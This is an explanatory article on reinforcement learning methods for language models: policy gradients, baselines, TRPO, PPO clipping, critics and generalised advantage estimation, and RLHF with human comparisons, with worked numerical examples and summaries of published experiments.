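# PPO, RLHF and DPO: what each removed, what each cost, and what outcome-based reinforcement learning kept

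## What are PPO, RLHF and DPO, and how are they related?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are used in post-training, which takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs earn more reward. RLHF is a series of training stages that starts from people's judgements of a model's responses and usually ends with PPO. DPO is a loss function, a quantity that training tries to make small, and it uses the same sort of human judgements without a reinforcement learning stage.

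PPO is an algorithm, RLHF is a pipeline and DPO is a loss function, so one cannot simply replace another. Popular accounts tend to present them as successive generations, with reinforcement learning on checkable answers (maths problems with known solutions, code with unit tests) as the newest. That is roughly the order in which language model developers adopted them, but it is a poor guide to what replaced what.

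### Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on human judgements had a vocabulary of 50,257. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end or hits a length limit. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

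$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\pi$ is the policy, reinforcement learning's term for a rule that gives a probability to each available action. In practice people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

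Reinforcement learning predates language models, and its vocabulary comes from agents that act in an environment. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, often with a discount on later ones. Lambert's lecture on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, maps these terms onto text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. An episode is one prompt and one complete response. The reward arrives only when the response is finished, and there is normally no discount, so the return is just the final score, apart from any penalties along the way.

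Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes "17 × 24 = 408". After the model writes the equals sign, the state is the prompt plus "17 × 24 =", and the next action is "408". When the response ends, a program compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1, which is the only reward for the whole response.

In this environment, unlike in a video game, nothing changes between actions except the text the model writes, and the only randomness is in sampling tokens. We can also treat the entire response as a single action and the prompt as the only state, which makes this a bandit problem (the name comes from slot machines). One system can combine both views. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its environment as a bandit but trains with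 PPO and applies a penalty at every token. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the whole-response view is more natural because partial responses have no true reward. If that is right, there is less need for a critic, the network in PPO that predicts the reward still to come from a partial response.

The reward can come from different sources. In a game, it is the score. In RLHF, it comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give any response a numerical score. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, it comes from a verifier, a program or rule that checks the final answer.

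### Starting points, limits and data

Reinforcement learning usually begins from a model that can already produce passable responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets it there by training it to imitate example responses, raising the probability of each token given the ones before it. Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from contractors. Plain SFT can copy good responses, but it cannot use the information that one response was better than another, which a reward supplies. SFT can also be skipped. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports training one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company put some supervised training back for the main R1 model.

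Once a model is chasing reward it can drift a long way from where it started, sometimes into text that scores well and reads badly. The standard brake is a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, together with a penalty on the KL divergence between it and the policy. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

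The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero if the two distributions agree. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats.

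Putting reward and penalty together gives the objective that most of the later sections keep coming back to:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues maximised this objective with a learned reward and found, in a test on sentiment, that letting the policy move further raised the reward but made the text less natural. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the same objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating new training problems, writes the goal of outcome-based reinforcement learning in the same form, with $r$ restricted to 0 or 1. The methods differ mostly in where $r$ comes from and how they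 maximise the objective.

They also differ in what data they train on. Online training uses responses from the current policy, so the data change as the model does: sample, score, update, sample again. Offline training uses a fixed dataset. PPO is online, and DPO in its original form is offline. Rafailov and colleagues count sampling during training among the significant computing costs of RLHF, and avoiding it is a large part of DPO's appeal. What online training gets for that cost is feedback on the mistakes the model makes now, where a fixed dataset may contain only those of an earlier or different model. (Older papers can confuse on this point. Ziegler and colleagues use "online" for gathering new human labels as training goes on, and their "offline" runs still draw fresh responses from the policy for PPO.)

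### The policy gradient and the baseline

Neural networks learn by gradients: compute how the quantity of interest changes with each parameter, then take a small step in the helpful direction. Expected reward makes this awkward, because a random draw of tokens stands between the parameters and the score, and one cannot differentiate through the draw. The policy gradient gets around the problem. Sample a response, score it, and change the parameters so as to raise the log-probability of what the model just wrote, in proportion to the reward it got:

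$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for this response, including any penalty, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. Expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$ over all possible responses, so its gradient contains $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$, which we can't sample from. The logarithm comes from substituting $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which turns the sum back into an average over the model's own responses, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it.

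This is roughly REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It gives every token in a response the same weight. In the multiplication example, the reward of 1 reinforces "17" and "=" as strongly as "408", and the tokens that matter stand out from those that were merely present only over many samples.

The gradient estimate is also noisy. Suppose the model has two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, and currently picks each half the time. A scores 10 and B scores 9. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice through $\pi_\theta(A)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so raising $\theta$ favours A. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If the model samples A, the estimated gradient is $10\times 0.5=+5$. If it samples B, the estimate is $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$. The average of the two is $+0.25$, the true gradient, which shifts the model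 slightly towards A. But sampling A gives a step 20 times as large as the true gradient, and sampling B gives one 18 times as large in the wrong direction. The update reinforces B because its score is positive, even though A scores higher.

If we subtract the average score, 9.5, from both rewards, drawing A gives $0.5\times 0.5=+0.25$ and drawing B gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=+0.25$. Both draws now yield the correct gradient. The noise vanishes here only because the example is symmetrical; in a real model it shrinks but remains.

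The number subtracted is the baseline, $b$, and $R-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, as long as $b$ does not depend on which response the model sampled. It changes the expected gradient by $-b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

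A baseline also helps when rewards are pass-or-fail. If A is a correct answer with a reward of 1 and B is a wrong answer with a reward of 0, then without a baseline, drawing B produces no update and the model learns nothing from its failures. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 gives A +0.5 and B −0.5, so the model can learn as much from drawing B as from drawing A.

A baseline can be a running average of past rewards, the average score of other responses to the same prompt, or a critic's prediction. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of each update. PPO estimates the advantage with a critic and limits updates with a technique called clipping.

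### An optimiser, a pipeline and a loss

Judging by the dates, RLHF did not grow out of PPO. Christiano, Leike and colleagues posted *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* on 12 June 2017, and John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI posted *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* on 20 July. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, asked which was better, and trained the agents on a reward function fitted to the answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The agents were trained with existing reinforcement learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots, and the paper noted that any suitable algorithm would do.

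OpenAI presented PPO as a general method, unrelated to human feedback, that was easier to implement and tune than its rivals. The announcement described tests on Atari games and simulated control tasks and did not mention language models. Ziegler and colleagues combined PPO with human feedback in a language model in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 with PPO against a reward model. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and DPO in 2023.

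PPO is an optimiser. It needs a reward for each episode, and it works the same way whether that reward comes from a game score, a reward model or a unit test. RLHF is a pipeline, which Rafailov and colleagues divide into three stages: SFT, collecting preferences and training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. The last stage needs an optimiser, but it doesn't have to be PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues used variants of REINFORCE instead and were still doing RLHF. DPO is a loss on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. It replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage, but still relies on SFT and human comparisons.

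The common paper heading "DPO versus PPO" is shorthand for DPO versus a reward model plus PPO. DPO could not replace PPO for training a walking robot with a known reward unless somebody first turned the robot's scores into preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning on language models continued after DPO. DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that uses the average score of a group of responses as its baseline and has no critic. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, describes the move from learned reward models to verifiers as running in parallel with these changes of algorithm. That account fits the history better than a single line of descent. In June 2026, *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the most popular algorithms as typically PPO-style or GRPO-style. Verifiers can also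 give way to learned rewards again. In research on language models themselves, where checking a proposal requires a costly training experiment, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a learned predictor of the experiment's result as the reward and occasionally corrects it with real runs.

The table sets out the parts that each of four common arrangements needs.

| Method | Source of reward | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Sampling during training |
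|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a known reward | Environment, such as a game score | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO | Human comparisons, through a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs, through an implicit reward | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome-based RL with a group baseline | Verifier | No | No | Optional | Yes, several responses per prompt |

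## How does PPO work, and what does its critic do?

A policy gradient estimate holds only for the policy that produced the samples. After one update, the batch comes from a slightly different policy than the current one, so a strictly correct method would discard it and collect another. This is wasteful when sampling is slow, as it is for simulated robots and long pieces of text. Taking several gradient steps on each batch would require fewer samples, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports that doing so with the ordinary policy gradient often causes "destructively large policy updates".

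The earlier example shows why, if we add noise to the scores. The model picks response A or B with equal probability, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. In one small batch it happens to draw only B, which scores 10.5 against a baseline of 9.5. One gradient step makes B slightly more likely, a small mistake that the next batch will probably correct. A hundred steps on the same batch push B's probability towards 1, because the batch contains only B, with scores above the baseline. The model then hardly ever draws A, so it gets almost no evidence that A is better.

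### TRPO's limit on each update

Before PPO, the leading answer was to limit how far the policy may move on one batch. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from an exact identity. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, with a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards, then the return of any new policy $\tilde\pi$ is

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)=\eta(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

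Here $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ under the old policy. The new policy is better if, on average, its actions improve on what the old policy would have done. That average is over the states the new policy visits, which are unknown until it is run. TRPO instead uses the states the old policy visited, which are already in the batch. The resulting estimate, $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$, is a surrogate for the true return. It matches the true return in value and gradient at the old policy, and becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away.

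Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The two sides are equal when the policy does not change, so any update that raises the right-hand side raises the true return by at least as much. With exact advantages, a learner that maximised the right-hand side at every update would never get worse. In practice the penalty is far too large. With a discount of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which limits the policy to tiny steps.

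So TRPO swaps the penalty for a hard constraint, and limits the average divergence across states instead of the largest:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]\le\delta$$

The fraction reweights the samples. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take an action, that action counts double. $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage, and the set of policies that satisfy the constraint is the trust region. In the locomotion experiments $\delta$ was 0.01. (This is a different use of KL divergence from the penalty in the previous section, which ties the policy to a frozen copy of its starting point. Here the comparison is with the policy that gathered the current batch, and it starts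 afresh with every batch.)

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one, which reduces the problem to a linear system $Fx=g$. The vector $g$ is the policy gradient, and the matrix $F$ measures how the divergence responds to each pair of parameters. $F$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so even for the 33,500-parameter network that played Atari games, it would have more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method solves the system using only products of $F$ and a vector, so TRPO never has to store the matrix. The algorithm then scales the step to the edge of the trust region and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, shortens it with a backtracking line search until the original constraint holds.

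TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in simulation. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient solved the two easier tasks but could not learn to hop or walk forward. Sources disagree about how much computation TRPO needs. Schulman and colleagues say it takes only slightly more than computing the gradient, while later papers call it computationally demanding. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* criticizes TRPO less for its computation than for being complicated and incompatible with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and with a policy and critic that share parameters.

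### The probability ratio and the clip

PPO keeps the reweighted objective and drops the constraint, along with the conjugate gradients and the line search. In their place it alters the objective so that ordinary gradient steps stop being worthwhile once the policy has moved far enough. Write the probability ratio as

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

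(Many papers call it $r_t$, which is easy to confuse with the reward.) If the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The clipped objective is

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. There are four ways for a ratio to fall outside them.

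| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Vanishes |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Survives |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Vanishes |
| 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Survives |

A ratio of 1.5 with an advantage of +1 means that the policy has already made a good action 50% more likely. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so this term's gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero at a ratio of 0.6 with an advantage of −1, where the policy has already made a bad action 40% less likely.

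At a ratio of 1.5 with an advantage of −1, the policy has made a bad action more likely. This can happen because all actions share the same parameters, so an update meant for one sample also changes the probabilities of others. The minimum is then the unclipped term, −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so its gradient pushes the bad action's probability back down.

Without the minimum, clipping would give −1.2 in that case, and the gradient would be zero just when the policy most needed correcting. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and training failed on all their simulated robotics tasks.

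The minimum also makes the objective pessimistic, so that it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, because improvements count only up to a limit while deteriorations count in full. But the surrogate is only an estimate of the true return, so this lower bound does not preserve the guarantee behind TRPO.

A full training loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    run the current policy in N environments for T steps each
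    store each action's probability under this policy (the "old" one)
    use the critic to estimate an advantage for every step
    for K passes over the N × T stored steps:
        for each minibatch of M steps:
            compute the ratios and the clipped objective
            take one gradient step on the policy and the critic
    discard the batch
```

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, for example, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used batches of 2,048 timesteps and made ten passes over each. They also point out that every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of a batch, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. Clipping matters only from the second step onwards, so it has no effect in a training run that takes one gradient step per batch.

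When the policy and critic share a network, PPO has to train both with one objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}-c_1L^{\mathrm{VF}}+c_2S$$

$L^{\mathrm{VF}}$ is the critic's error, and $S$ is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight these two terms. The entropy bonus encourages exploration, but many implementations leave it out.

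### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

Everything above takes the advantage as given, and supplying it is the critic's job. Write $V(s)$ for its prediction in state $s$. The critic learns by regression on what actually happened:

$$L^{\mathrm{VF}}=\big(V(s_t)-V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}\big)^2$$

The critic's simplest training target is the sum of rewards that followed state $s_t$. If half the responses to a prompt earn 1 and half earn 0, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5. This is also the expected reward, which makes it a sensible baseline. The critic learns from the same batches as the policy, so its predictions are poor at first and must be updated as the policy changes.

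Suppose a response has three tokens, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. No reward remains after the last token, so the value there is 0. We could credit each token with the final reward minus the prediction made just before it, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Or we could credit each token only with the immediate change in the prediction. The first token raised the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, so it gets 0.1. The second raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, so it gets 0.2. The third also gets 0.2, because the critic predicted 0.8 and the actual reward was 1.

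Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a formula that covers both methods and everything between them. (They credit earlier papers with the formula itself.) The change in forecast at step $t$, including any reward $r_t$ received there, is the residual $\delta_t$, and the advantage is a weighted sum of residuals from that step onwards:

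$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights shrink. With no discount ($\gamma=1$), the example works out as follows.

| Token | Reward | Value before it | Residual | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
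| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backward from the last token. With $\lambda=0.95$, the last token gets 0.2, the second gets $0.2+0.95\times0.2=0.39$, and the first gets $0.1+0.95\times0.39\approx0.47$.

The best column depends on how much one trusts the critic. Suppose the prediction of 0.6 is wrong, and only 30% of responses that begin with this first token succeed. The token cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, so its true advantage is −0.2. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is always +0.1, which has the wrong sign. This error is bias, and collecting more samples will not correct it until the critic improves. With $\lambda=1$ the estimate is +0.5 when the response succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, which averages to the correct −0.2. But the individual estimates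 have high variance. None is close to −0.2, and three in ten have the wrong sign.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because it can make training settle on a poor policy however much data there is. In their experiments, $\lambda=0$ was too biased to work well, and the best values were usually between 0.9 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and the robot learned to run stably from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. The critic's contribution varied by task. When the same robot was learning to stand up, a critic always helped, but $\lambda=0.96$ and $\lambda=1$ worked about equally well.

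A discount $\gamma$ below 1 also reduces noise, by giving distant rewards less weight, but it introduces bias even if the critic is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong. Together the two parameters set a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, and residuals far beyond it have little weight. At $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$ the horizon is 20 steps, and a residual 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.006. In a response of several hundred tokens, the final reward would then affect the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. This is one reason some methods for language models set $\lambda$ to 1 or omit the critic.

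PPO computes the advantages before it updates the critic on the same batch. If it updated the critic first, then in the extreme case the critic would fit the batch perfectly, every residual would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

### The 2017 experiments

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* first compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robotics tasks, with a million timesteps of training and three random seeds for each task. It scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

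| Limit on the update | Setting and average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1: 0.76; ε = 0.2: 0.82; ε = 0.3: 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003: 0.68; target 0.01: 0.74; target 0.03: 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3: 0.62; β = 1: 0.71; β = 3: 0.72; β = 10: 0.69 |

The PPO paper also proposed an adaptive penalty. After each update, this method doubles the penalty coefficient if the policy moved more than 1.5 times the target divergence, and halves it if the policy moved less than the target divided by 1.5.

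Removing the limit clearly hurt performance, although the average score is negative only because of one task, HalfCheetah, where training ended far worse than random. The case for clipping over a penalty is weaker. The best clipped setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but clipping at 0.3 scored below several of the penalties. The fixed penalty was also less sensitive to its coefficient than one would expect from the argument for TRPO's constraint, since varying the coefficient more than thirtyfold moved the score only between 0.62 and 0.72. PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ also outperformed TRPO and four other methods on almost all of the seven tasks.

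The Atari experiments compared PPO on 49 games with A2C, the advantage actor-critic method from the previous section, and ACER, an actor-critic method that stores past experience and reuses it. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. So PPO usually learned faster, but ACER more often played better by the end of training. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" claims that PPO performed about as well as ACER with a much simpler algorithm.

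### Clipping does not enforce a trust region

Clipping does not ensure that the new policy stays close to the old one, despite what PPO's name suggests. Wang and colleagues measured the ratios during training with $\epsilon=0.2$, which sets a nominal upper limit of 1.2. The largest ratio rose above 4 on all their robotics tasks, and on three of them more than 30% of the ratios were out of range.

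A zero gradient stops a sample from pushing its own ratio further out of range, but updates from other samples in the batch can still do so because they change the same parameters. Wang and colleagues checked about a million samples and found the conditions for this in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, can add to the drift.

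Even if every ratio in the batch stayed within its limits, the policy could still change a lot, because the batch contains only the actions that the old policy took. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first is sampled. Training leaves its probability at 0.5, so its ratio is exactly 1, but the second action's probability rises to almost 0.5 and the third's falls to one in a million. The KL divergence from the old policy is now about 2.9 nats, nearly 300 times the limit in TRPO's locomotion experiments, and it grows without bound as the third probability approaches zero. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 would enforce a different trust region, which limits the total change in probability. This limit applies only if the ratios actually stay in that range.

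Fixed limits on the ratio also allow rare actions much smaller absolute changes in probability than common ones. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient vanishes, while one at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. An action that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, since its probability would have to exceed 1. *BandPO* (2026) argues that fixed limits suppress unusual but effective choices in language model training, where most tokens have low probability at any given point. It proposes limits that vary with the action's probability.

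Several proposed repairs replace the zero gradient with one that points back. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, use a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$. At a ratio of 1.5, with an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO's gradient is zero, but the slope here is $1-0.5/0.2=-1.5$, which pulls the ratio back towards 1.2. Xie and colleagues report better results than PPO, particularly with large networks. Wang and colleagues' own fix is triggered by KL divergence instead of the ratio, and it then pushes the policy back. On a two-legged walking task, it reached the target score in a little over half the timesteps PPO needed, and its average reward late in training was about 25% higher.

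PPO can still keep successive policies close on average. On a humanoid task, Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios consistently broke the limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed comparable to TRPO's. They used well-tuned settings, though, and suspect that the tuning was largely responsible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends monitoring an approximate KL divergence even with clipping.

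### How much depends on the code

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* described PPO as a change of a few lines to an ordinary policy gradient program. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine additional features in OpenAI's released code that the paper had mentioned barely or not at all. Among other things, the code rescaled rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalised the observations, gradually lowered the learning rate, chose the networks' initial weights in a particular way and clipped the critic's updates as well as the policy's. The TRPO programs that people compared with PPO had none of these features.

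Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without the extras to separate the effects of the algorithm and the extras, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. They also trained PPO with the extras but without clipping.

| Method | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
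| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO as released scores clearly higher than plain TRPO, but when both have the extras, the gap nearly closes on Hopper, shrinks by about half on Walker2d and reverses on Humanoid. Adding the extras to a fixed algorithm changed scores on these tasks by as much as 557, 421 and 444 points respectively, while switching algorithm with the extras held fixed changed them by at most 242, 99 and 224.

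Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that PPO does not need clipping to perform well. An earlier paper from the same group had made a similar claim, which Wang and colleagues had already disputed because training failed on all their tasks when they removed clipping. The hyperparameters partly explain the disagreement. The best settings Engstrom and colleagues found for the version without clipping used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. These smaller steps seem to have restrained the policy in place of clipping. Even then, the unclipped version was clearly behind PPO on Walker2d. This suggests that something has to restrain the policy, and that clipping is a convenient way to do it without careful tuning of the learning rate.

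*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, supports that reading. The researchers put more than 50 design choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks. PPO's clipped loss did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When they tuned each loss's own settings separately, PPO's still did best on the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, probably because it cannot handle repeated passes over the same data. Because all the losses ran in the same code, this study is better evidence for clipping than the 2017 comparison, which used separate programs.

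The same study found large effects from details that papers seldom mention. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer improved performance on the humanoid task by 66%. Normalising observations was crucial on four of the five tasks. Clipping the critic's updates, which OpenAI's code did by default, hurt performance at every threshold the study tested.

Reproducing PPO from its paper is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2022 list by Huang and colleagues of 37 implementation details needed to match PPO's results on Atari games. Using existing code doesn't guarantee the same results either. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching hyperparameters. Three of them beat a professional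 human tester's score in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%.

Even the three good versions differed significantly on nine games. One cause was the limit on episode length, which OpenAI's original code set higher than the other two did. Giving OpenAI's code the same limit as the others cut its average score on Atlantis from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million and removed the discrepancy on three of the nine games. Hundal and colleagues also tested differences in how the programs clipped and averaged gradients, but neither explained the discrepancies on the other six.

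## How can human comparisons stand in for a reward function?

A game score or an answer check can supply the reward that PPO needs, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a good summary. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. On pairs of summaries from a model trained only by imitation, ROUGE agreed with the human labellers about 57% of the time. On summaries from a better model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

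People can recognise a good summary and so could reward the model themselves, but reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than they have time to give. Researchers therefore ask people to judge a small share of the model's outputs, and train a network to predict how they would judge the rest.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On a ten-point scale, one person's 7 is another's 5, and the same person's standards drift over an afternoon.

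They also used tasks with a known reward to test whether a network learns better from comparisons between clips than from the clips' true total rewards. On simulated robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals vary so much in size. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

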